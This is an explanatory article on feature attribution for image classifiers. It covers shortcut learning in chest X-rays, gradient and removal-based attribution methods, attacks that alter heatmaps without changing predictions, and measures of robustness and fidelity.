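# Robust feature attribution and its use in guiding what a model relies on

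## Attributions, shortcuts and masks

A feature attribution scores each feature of an input by how much it matters to a machine-learning model's output on that input. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap over the picture. Researchers use attributions to check what a model bases its predictions on. Some also use them in training, to push a model away from features it should ignore. The usual motivating example for this use in training is chest X-rays.

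### Pneumonia and the hospital tag

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new images from the two training hospitals, the network reached 0.931, while a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861. On the Indiana images, the network reached 0.815.

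A model that uses only the hospital can therefore come close to a good score, and the hospital is easy to identify from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

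*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), among others, cites this study as a case of a model exploiting hospital tags to diagnose pneumonia. This slightly overstates what the heatmaps show, because they come from the network that names the hospital, not the one that diagnoses pneumonia. A resampling experiment in the same study is better evidence. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a better clue to pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

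DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, went further and edited the images. They trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Then they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. On X-rays from outside hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

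That swap measures *reliance*, which is how far a model's output would change if someone changed or removed a feature. An attribution is a calculation that may or may not match this behaviour. The marker is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists scanner manufacturer, surgical ink on skin photographs and chest drains as other shortcuts. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested MedCLIP, a more recent model pre-trained on X-rays and medical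 text, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812). That gap is hard to interpret because some of the drain labels were wrong. Three of the five images that the team checked by eye showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

A model doesn't necessarily rely on the parts of an image it attends to. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that weight some parts of the input more than others. They found one head that concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched that head off in a classifier trained on X-rays, 5% of predictions changed, and they changed about as often in images without the corner pattern as in those with it. Switching off three such heads changed 10%, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza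 and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the corner text redundantly, in more heads than they found. They may be right, but the result fits just as well with predictions that don't depend on the text. The head also behaved this way in a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, before any training on X-rays, so its attention to the corner isn't by itself evidence of a learned medical shortcut.

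### The input gradient

Write the classifier as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a score, say for pneumonia. The *input gradient* is the list of its partial derivatives:

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one feature moves slightly and the rest stay put.

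Take a toy model with two features, where $x_1$ is the cloudiness of the lungs and $x_2$ is the brightness of the hospital tag:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 5x_2$$

The gradient is $(2, 5)$ at every input. Erasing a tag of brightness 1 lowers the score by 5, exactly as the gradient predicts. Attribution and reliance agree here, and both show that the model is a bad pneumonia detector.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the same observation about linear models and carried it over to deep networks with a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a particular image $x_0$,

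$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla_x f(x_0)^\top (x - x_0)$$

so the gradient at $x_0$ stands in for the weights of a linear model. Their *saliency map* is the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. It costs a single backward pass through the network, which is a large part of its appeal. The approximation only holds near $x_0$, though, and most of the trouble with gradient attributions comes from how small "near" can be.

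### Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and removal

The gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output, even when it is the only feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is a standard building block of neural networks. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

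Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, picks a baseline input $x'$ (for images, often an all-black picture) and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals the change in the output, because the scores from integrated gradients always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

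Saliency maps tend to look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem random to a person. To reduce this speckle, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. The researchers judged the results mostly by eye and said they did not know whether the speckle is an artefact or reflects scattered pixels that the network uses.

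The third family does not use gradients. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods all simulate the removal of features, measure how the model's behaviour changes, and summarise the effect of each feature. The two best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME removes random subsets of features, records the model's outputs, fits a linear model to them and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the change in output when a given feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. All these methods must replace a removed feature with something, such as a default value or a sample from other data, and the choice affects the scores.

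These methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, where the output is 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so it gets all the credit and the method returns $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value returns $(½, ½)$, because neither feature raises the minimum until the other has also moved from its baseline value. Both attributions add up to the output, and it's hard to say which is right. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on assumptions about what to compare the input with and how to get from one to the other. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between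 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Masks

Someone has to annotate which features *should* matter, because an attribution doesn't show this. The annotation is usually a *mask*, a list $m$ as long as the input, with a 1 for every irrelevant feature and a 0 for every relevant one. Ghitu and colleagues also allow values in between. For an X-ray, an annotator might put 1 on the pixels of the hospital tag and 0 on the lungs.

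Multiplying the mask and the gradient entry by entry, written $m \odot \nabla_x f(x)$, keeps only the attribution on features the model ought to ignore. In the toy model, the mask is $(0, 1)$, the gradient is $(2, 5)$ and the product is $(0, 5)$. A developer would like to eliminate the 5, and can add it to the training loss because it depends on the model's parameters.

A mask covers only what the annotator thought of, and in the X-ray case the shortcut is spread across most of the image. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and tested how well their network could identify the hospital from each one. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Masking the metal token would leave nearly all of those regions uncovered, and you can't mask most of the chest. Masks work much better for shortcuts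 in one spot, like a tag or a ruler, than for a scanner's characteristic grain.

### Small changes to the input

The rest of the vocabulary concerns what happens close to an input. The *ball* of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon\}$$

If distance means the largest change to any one pixel, this set contains every image you can make by changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, these images all look the same to a person.

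A network can respond differently to two inputs that look the same to a person. An *adversarial example* is an input altered imperceptibly to change the model's prediction. The toy model shows where this weakness comes from. Lowering both features by $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $2\epsilon + 5\epsilon = 7\epsilon$, the sum of the gradient's entries times $\epsilon$. With only two features, this change is small. But Zech and colleagues fed their networks images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the sum 50,176 terms for each colour channel, and an attacker can choose the direction of every change so that they all push the score the same way.

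*Adversarial training* is the standard defence. Ordinary training picks parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $\ell$ small on the training examples. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst input in the ball around each example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f^\theta(x^{(i)} + \xi),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the correct label of example $i$ and $\xi$ is the change to its input. The inner maximization represents the attack, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to withstand it. Finding the exact maximum is generally infeasible for a deep network, so in practice training takes a few gradient steps on the input and uses the worst point found.

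All this concerns predictions. For attributions the quantity to watch is *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the input moves. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, measures it:

$$\nabla_x f(x + \xi) \approx \nabla_x f(x) + H(x)\,\xi$$

A linear model has no curvature, so the toy model's attribution was $(2, 5)$ everywhere. If the model is instead $f(x) = 2x_1 + 5x_2^2$, the gradient is $(2, 10x_2)$. The tag's score is then 5 at brightness 0.5 and 6 at brightness 0.6, and it would change faster if the curvature were higher. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at creases, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at each crease. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the relevant measure is how much the gradient changes over a small distance, not its rate of change at a point.

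In real networks, the gradient can change a lot between nearly identical images. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph, added noise too faint for a person to notice, and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. That noise was random, but someone who wants a particular heatmap can search the ball around the original image for an input that produces it.

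An attribution like that is unreliable both as evidence about a model and as a training target. Can an attribution be made stable under small changes to the input? If a developer then trains a network to have low attribution on the hospital tag, does the network stop relying on the tag, or does only the heatmap change?

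## How a small input change alters an attribution but not the prediction

Suppose an attacker has a trained network and an input $x$, and wants to change the attribution without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set this up as an optimisation problem. Write $A(x)$ for the attribution at $x$ and $D$ for a measure of how far apart two attributions are. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

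$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. In an ordinary adversarial attack the prediction is the thing to change. Here it is a constraint, and a fairly loose one, because the network's confidence can drop a long way before the predicted class changes. Later attackers mostly used a stricter version, in which the output itself has to stay nearly fixed: $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x)$.

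### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

Subtracting one list of scores from the other is a poor choice for $D$ because doubling every score makes the difference large, even though the heatmap looks the same once it is rescaled for display. Most papers on this topic therefore compare how the two lists rank the features.

*Top-k intersection* is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that are still among the $k$ highest after the change. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of those features at $x$, it equals

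$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x+\delta)|}{k}$$

*Rank correlation* uses all the features. Rank them by score before and after the change, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. Spearman's version for $n$ features is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 if the order of the features is the same, −1 if it has reversed and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) uses Kendall's version, which counts how many pairs of features keep their order.

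For example, suppose the scores of five features change from $(5, 4, 3, 2, 1)$ to $(1, 4, 3, 2, 5)$. The top two features were the first and second, and are now the fifth and second, so the top-2 intersection is ½. The first and fifth features each moved four ranks, so Spearman's rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 6 \cdot 32/120 = -0.6$.

Top-k intersection ignores everything outside the top $k$, while rank correlation gives thousands of pixels with scores near zero as much weight as the few that a person would notice. Neither measure accounts for where the pixels are, so a heatmap that shifts sideways by one pixel can lose most of its top-k overlap and still look the same. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues raise this objection in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* and add their own measure, which compares neighbourhoods of pixels.

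### Height and slope

A function of two features is enough to show the effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \frac{2}{1000}\sin(1000\,x_2), \qquad \nabla f = \big(1,\; 2\cos(1000\,x_2)\big)$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 2)$, so $x_2$ ranks first. At $x_2 = 0.00157$, where $1000\,x_2$ is almost $\pi/2$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ to two decimal places, so $x_1$ ranks first. The output changes by 0.002, but the feature ranking reverses, which gives a rank correlation of −1 and a top-1 intersection of zero. If $x_2$ increases to 0.00314, the gradient becomes $(1, -2)$ and the output returns to its starting value.

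The output depends on the function's height, while the gradient depends on its slope. A ripple $\frac{a}{\omega}\sin(\omega x)$ has height $a/\omega$ and maximum slope $a$, and the distance from its steepest point to the nearest flat point is $\pi/(2\omega)$. Raising $\omega$ makes the ripple lower and narrower but leaves its maximum slope unchanged and increases its maximum curvature, $a\omega$. In the example, the ripple is only 0.002 high, but its curvature reaches 2,000.

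Both gradients are correct as slopes, but $(1, 0)$ is a much better guide to what this model relies on, because no change to $x_2$ can ever move the output by more than 0.004. Ghorbani and colleagues say something similar about real networks, that the saliency map is accurate at both inputs and the fragility is in the network. Integrated gradients would handle this function well. With a baseline of zero, it gives $x_2$ a score equal to the sine term, which is never larger than 0.002. The next section discusses whether an attribution ought to stay fixed at all.

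The same thing happens in many dimensions. A second-order expansion gives

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

while the gradient, as in the previous section, changes by about $H\delta$. An attacker can choose $\delta$ at right angles to the gradient, which makes the first term of the output change zero. What remains contains $\delta$ twice, while the gradient change contains it only once. So for a step of length 0.01 in a direction where the curvature is 100, the output changes by about 0.005 and the gradient by about 1. An image with 50,000 pixels has 49,999 independent directions at right angles to the gradient, and the attacker needs only one in which the curvature is high.

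### Jumps in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only at the boundaries between linear pieces. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is a small ReLU network, because it equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(1.001, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1, 1.001)$, but its output is 1.001 at both points. Changing each feature by 0.001 therefore moves all the attribution from the first feature to the second without changing the output. Away from the boundary, the same change would not affect the gradient. The gradient's fragility at a given input thus depends on how close the nearest boundaries are and how sharply the gradient changes across them.

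The flat pieces cause a practical difficulty for the attacker, who would like to follow the derivative of the attribution towards a crease. That derivative is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution is to replace each ReLU with *softplus*, a smooth approximation:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The softplus follows the ReLU more closely as $\beta$ increases. The attacker computes the change $\delta$ on the softplus copy of the network, then applies it to the original network's input.

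Softplus also makes the geometry easier to state exactly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, consider the surface of all inputs with the same output, the equivalent of a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Someone who moves along the surface keeps the output exactly constant, and the gradient turns as much as the surface bends. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1 and $d(x, x')$ the distance between two nearby points measured along the surface. For a softplus network whose gradient doesn't vanish in the region, they prove that

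$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(x, x')$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface nearby and $C$ depends on the network's weights. This is an upper limit. It doesn't prove that a highly curved network has fragile attributions, only that a gently curved one can't, and that is the basis for the remedies that lower curvature. It also gives no limit for a ReLU network, since $\beta$ would have to be infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues have some experimental support for blaming curvature, though: when they took manipulated images and recomputed the heatmaps with a smoothed version of the same network, the original heatmaps came back.

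The number of features also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues consider the simplest nonlinear model, $g(w^\top x)$, whose gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$. As with adversarial examples, many tiny changes that all push $w^\top x$ the same way add up, so the gradient can change more in higher dimensions. This model is a bit odd as an illustration of fragility, because its gradient always points along $w$. The scores all grow or shrink together and their ranking never changes, so the attribution is perfectly stable by either of the measures above. The ranking can change only if the network has at least two units that respond to different combinations of features. The prediction about dimension does fit Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, in which attributions for small CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than those for full-sized photographs.

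### The experiments of 2017 and 2019

For the main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues sampled 512 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images. SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network, classified all of them correctly. The researchers attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

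Top-k intersection has no useful derivative, so the attacks maximise substitutes for it. One attack lowers the total score of the pixels that were originally in the top $k$. Another moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as it can. A targeted attack raises the score inside a region the attacker picks. Each attack takes up to 300 steps. In each step, it moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the substitute, then trims any change larger than $\epsilon$. The attacker keeps the image whose attribution changed most among those that still have the original predicted class.

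The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks reduced both the top-1000 intersection and the rank correlation far more than random noise of the same size. The predicted labels stayed the same and the confidence didn't change significantly. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, which fits the sine example, but the attacks still altered its attributions. In one targeted attack, a change of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel moved the heatmap from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues give only examples of the targeted attack, because someone has to pick a sensible region in each image, so it's hard to tell how often it would work.

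Dombrowski and colleagues filled that gap two years later. They chose an entire heatmap $A^{t}$ in advance and searched for an image $x'$ close to $x$ that minimised

$$\|A(x') - A^{t}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the attribution towards the chosen heatmap. The second keeps the whole vector of class probabilities close to its original value, which is much stricter than keeping the label. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The experiments used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and covered six attribution methods. For each method, the attack was run on 100 randomly chosen images, with each target heatmap taken from another random image. For instance, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat.

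The manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The latter passes scores backwards through the network using its own rules instead of derivatives. The predicted class did not change for any image, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results. The curvature theorem covers only the plain gradient, so the evidence for the other methods is experimental.

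Both teams had complete access to the network and needed its weights to differentiate the attribution with respect to the pixels. Few outsiders would have the weights of a hospital's or bank's private model.

### Newer models and weaker attackers

The problem is not limited to older networks such as VGG-16 and SqueezeNet. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat it as well documented that an attacker can produce an arbitrary heatmap with a negligible change in the prediction. More recent experiments have extended the result to other architectures and to attackers with less access.

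Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assume an attacker who sees only the model's predictions and heatmaps and has some images of the class the model ranks second. In one step, the attacker faintly blends the most important pixels of such an image into the original. They tested the attack on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, and measured the total change in the heatmap's scores as a percentage of their original total. Unlike rank correlation, this measure also counts a heatmap that merely becomes brighter. At one of the fainter settings, the transformer's saliency map changed by 49.8% and its confidence in the original class by 0.75 percentage points. Gaussian noise at the same setting changed the map by 23.6%. On the ResNet, the attack did little better than noise, with 48.9% against 40.1%. This weaker attacker can therefore disturb a heatmap but can't choose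 what the new one looks like, which the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues allowed.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, study heatmaps for CLIP, a family of vision-language models that match images with text. These heatmaps score each image patch by how similar its internal representation is to that of a phrase such as "bench", rather than using input gradients. The attack tries to move the high scores to patches unrelated to the bench. Across three versions of CLIP, it left roughly 62–71% of the top-scoring patches in place on ImageNet and 84–93% on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. (These percentages are top-k intersections, converted from the overlap ratio that the paper reports.) The attack therefore changed the heatmaps but fell far short of controlling them arbitrarily.

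Babadi and Karimipour's evidence that the predictions held is also weaker than it looks. No probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but in their own comparison with ordinary adversarial attacks, attacks that did change the predicted label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. A change this small therefore doesn't show that the label stayed the same. Better evidence comes from the two cases in that comparison where they report the label directly, and the new attack left it unchanged in both. They write in their introduction that the attacker needs no access to the model's parameters, but their threat model gives the attacker gradients, which in practice requires having the weights. This is no obstacle for CLIP, whose weights are public.

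### Noise, compression and training

A model's owner is a more plausible attacker of its explanations than someone who can tamper with an X-ray, because that person could usually change the diagnosis instead and do more harm. The owner has full access to the model and might want an auditor to see a harmless-looking heatmap. Ivankay and colleagues worry about the opposite case in credit scoring, where someone could make a fair model look as if it had refused a loan because of the applicant's race. These concerns are reasonable, but they probably don't apply to most people who train image classifiers.

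Random noise can also change attributions. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. In the *EXIAA* tests, noise changed attributions about as much as the attack did when both had the same effect on the model's confidence. Stronger noise changed the transformer's saliency map by 52.4% while changing its confidence by 0.75 points, the same as the attack. This suggests that the attack's main advantage over noise is that it needs a fainter change to the image.

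Methods that don't use gradients have the same problem. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME varied most. They attributed LIME's greater variation to its use of a few large blocks of pixels, since adding or removing a single block from the explanation changes much of the heatmap.

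Such changes occur in medical images during ordinary use. Repetto and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on eight networks and three medical datasets, using JPEG compression, speckle noise, reduced contrast and deliberate attacks. The heatmaps were often unstable even when a person couldn't see the change to the image. Some methods were clearly more robust than others under attack, but none stood out under ordinary corruption, because some kept the highlighted region in place while others kept the individual pixel scores steady.

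Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise changed the top pixels but left the overall shape of the heatmap much the same. A radiologist might well see the same region highlighted in both heatmaps, so the 30% figure probably exaggerates the problem for a human reader.

It's less of an exaggeration for training, where the loss depends on the scores of exactly the masked pixels. Some of the variation should average out over a large masked area, but less of it will over a small hospital tag. In the sine example, suppose the developer masks $x_2$ and penalises the square of its gradient. The penalty is 4 if a training image has $x_2 = 0$, and practically zero if it has $x_2 = 0.00157$. Two copies of one X-ray, saved at different JPEG qualities, could therefore push the network's parameters in different directions. A low penalty on the copy in the training set also wouldn't give the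 developer much assurance about the other copy.

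## Robust, faithful and plausible attributions told apart

A training penalty requires scores that are stable and match what the model relies on, and someone has to decide which features the model should rely on. Each requirement corresponds to a different property. An attribution is *robust* if it changes little when the input changes slightly, *faithful* (or high in *fidelity*) if it matches what the model actually relies on, and *plausible* if it agrees with what a human annotator marked as relevant.

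The toy model $f(x) = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ from the first section shows that an attribution can be robust and faithful without being plausible. Its gradient is constant and matches the model's reliance exactly, but five sevenths of the score falls on the hospital tag. A method that returned a more plausible map for this model would be worse, because the map would be less faithful. Sarpong and Commey cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that research on text models often confuses plausibility with faithfulness.

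### Gradient fragility and its rivals

For the input gradient, a natural measure of robustness is *gradient fragility*, the largest change in the gradient over all inputs within distance $\epsilon$:

$$\Gamma_\epsilon(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big\|\nabla_x f(x+\delta) - \nabla_x f(x)\big\|$$

The fragility of $2x_1 + 5x_2^2$, whose gradient is $(2, 10x_2)$, is $10\epsilon$ everywhere. The fragility of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is zero if the ball around $x$ stays on one side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, and $\sqrt{2}$ if the ball crosses it, however small $\epsilon$ is. Replacing the gradient with another attribution gives the more general measure that Sarpong and Commey list as Max-Sensitivity.

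Fragility is a maximum over infinitely many inputs, so a search for the worst $\delta$ gives only a lower bound on it. Fragility also grows with the scale of the model's output.

Top-k intersection doesn't depend on scale, but it counts a one-pixel shift of the heatmap as a failure. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, relax it. Let $N_w(T)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $T$. They compute

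$$\frac{\big|T_k(x) \cap N_w\big(T_k(x+\delta)\big)\big|}{k}$$

which is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. (They also compute the reverse, the share of new top pixels that have an old one nearby.) Setting $w = 0$ gives back the ordinary top-k intersection. For one photograph of a flower under attack, the value was 0.14 with $w = 0$, 0.37 with $w = 1$ and 0.62 with $w = 2$.

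The attacks of 2017 look considerably weaker when top-k intersection allows for small shifts in pixel position. On handwritten digits, the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues left the top-k intersection for integrated gradients near 40%, but above 90% with a tolerance of one pixel. On ImageNet, random noise left the intersection for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50 at 26%, or 71% with a tolerance of three pixels.

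The tolerance alone accounts for some of that increase. With $w = 3$, each top pixel has a window of 49 pixels. A thousand windows that didn't overlap would cover 49,000 pixels, nearly all of a 224-by-224 image. Top pixels tend to cluster, so their windows overlap and cover less, but a chance level would have been useful for comparison.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare heatmaps of original and perturbed flower photographs. They counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with their measure and 30% as agreeing with top-k intersection. This coding was generous, because the 70% included people who thought the two maps differed but could relate both to the image. The survey still supports the more modest claim that many "failed" heatmaps look fine to people.

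A different objection concerns the model's output. Suppose an attack lowers a model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.51 and the heatmap changes as well. The label is the same, but the heatmap may simply have followed a real change in the model's behaviour. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) separates attribution robustness from *prediction robustness*, which only requires the label to stay the same throughout the ball. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests mix the two, so that a fragile network makes a sound attribution method look bad. They count a nearby input $\tilde{x}$ as similar only if the model's output is similar too:

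$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F_y(\tilde{x}) - F_y(x)| \le \tau$$

Here $F_y$ is the *logit* of the predicted class $y$, its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Their robustness measure is the average distance $\|A(\tilde{x}) - A(x)\|_2$ over such inputs. They find these inputs by training a small image generator for each test image.

They compared eight attribution methods on well-trained and badly trained networks for digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order on both kinds of network, while the order changed under older measures. They conclude that their measure reflects the attribution method, not the network. But the order could also have stayed the same because the definition doesn't rescale the scores, so a method that produces small numbers would rank well on any network.

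The condition on the output is also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high $\tau$, and the examples they show use 5. If the other logits stay fixed, an increase of 5 in one logit multiplies the odds of that class by about 148. The principle is sound but not new. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) had already assumed, in *Is your explanation stable?*, that explanations should be similar when both the inputs and the outputs are similar.

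### Tests of fidelity

To test fidelity, you change the input and check whether the output responds as the attribution predicts. In a *deletion* test, you remove features in order of their scores, highest first, and plot the output as you go. If the attribution is faithful, the curve should fall quickly, so a small area under it is good. An *insertion* test starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a large area under the curve is good.

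At $(1, 1)$, the toy model outputs 7. The gradient ranks the tag first, and deleting features in that order gives outputs of 7, 2 and 0. The opposite order gives 7, 5 and 0. With straight lines joining the points, the areas under the two curves are 5.5 and 8.5. A smaller area is better, so the test correctly ranks the gradient's order higher. These scores remain in common use. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit of 17 attribution methods that can use them to choose an explanation automatically.

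A half-deleted image, such as an X-ray with hundreds of black holes, resembles nothing in the training data, so a drop in the network's output is ambiguous. The holes may have removed real evidence, or the network may behave erratically on damaged images. The replacement value also matters, since painting a pixel black does nothing if it was already black.

Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy by Hooker and colleagues, who remove the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, train a new network on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random features were removed. Since the new network has seen such altered images in training, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. But the new network is not the one being examined, and it can learn to use features that the original ignored. The method also requires a full training run for every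 point on the curve.

Kiourti and colleagues tested fidelity by replacing random sets of features with baseline values and correlating the change in the output with the sum of the attribution scores in each set. SmoothGrad came second for robustness and last for fidelity, while integrated gradients was less robust than SmoothGrad but more faithful. They ask whether there is a trade-off between the two properties.

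Part of this result may come from a mismatch of units. Suppose the toy model receives cloudiness 1 and tag brightness 0.1. Removing the cloudiness lowers the score by 2 and removing the tag lowers it by 0.5, but the gradient is $(2, 5)$. The correlation between the gradient's entries and the drops in score is −1, even though the gradient describes the model perfectly. Multiplying each entry by the feature's value gives $(2, 0.5)$ and a correlation of 1. Integrated gradients includes such a factor, but SmoothGrad doesn't.

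There is also some theory against a general trade-off. *Infidelity*, a measure that Sarpong and Commey attribute to Yeh and colleagues, draws a random change $I$ and compares the predicted effect with the actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top A(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Yeh and colleagues showed that smoothing an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more robust and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase its infidelity. The sine function from the previous section shows how this can happen. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 2)$, which is accurate for tiny changes. But for a change of 0.1 in $x_2$, it predicts an effect of 0.2, when the output can change by at most 0.002. Averaging the gradient over many ripples brings the score for $x_2$ close to zero, which is both steadier and more accurate at that distance. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between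 fidelity at a point and fidelity over a neighbourhood.

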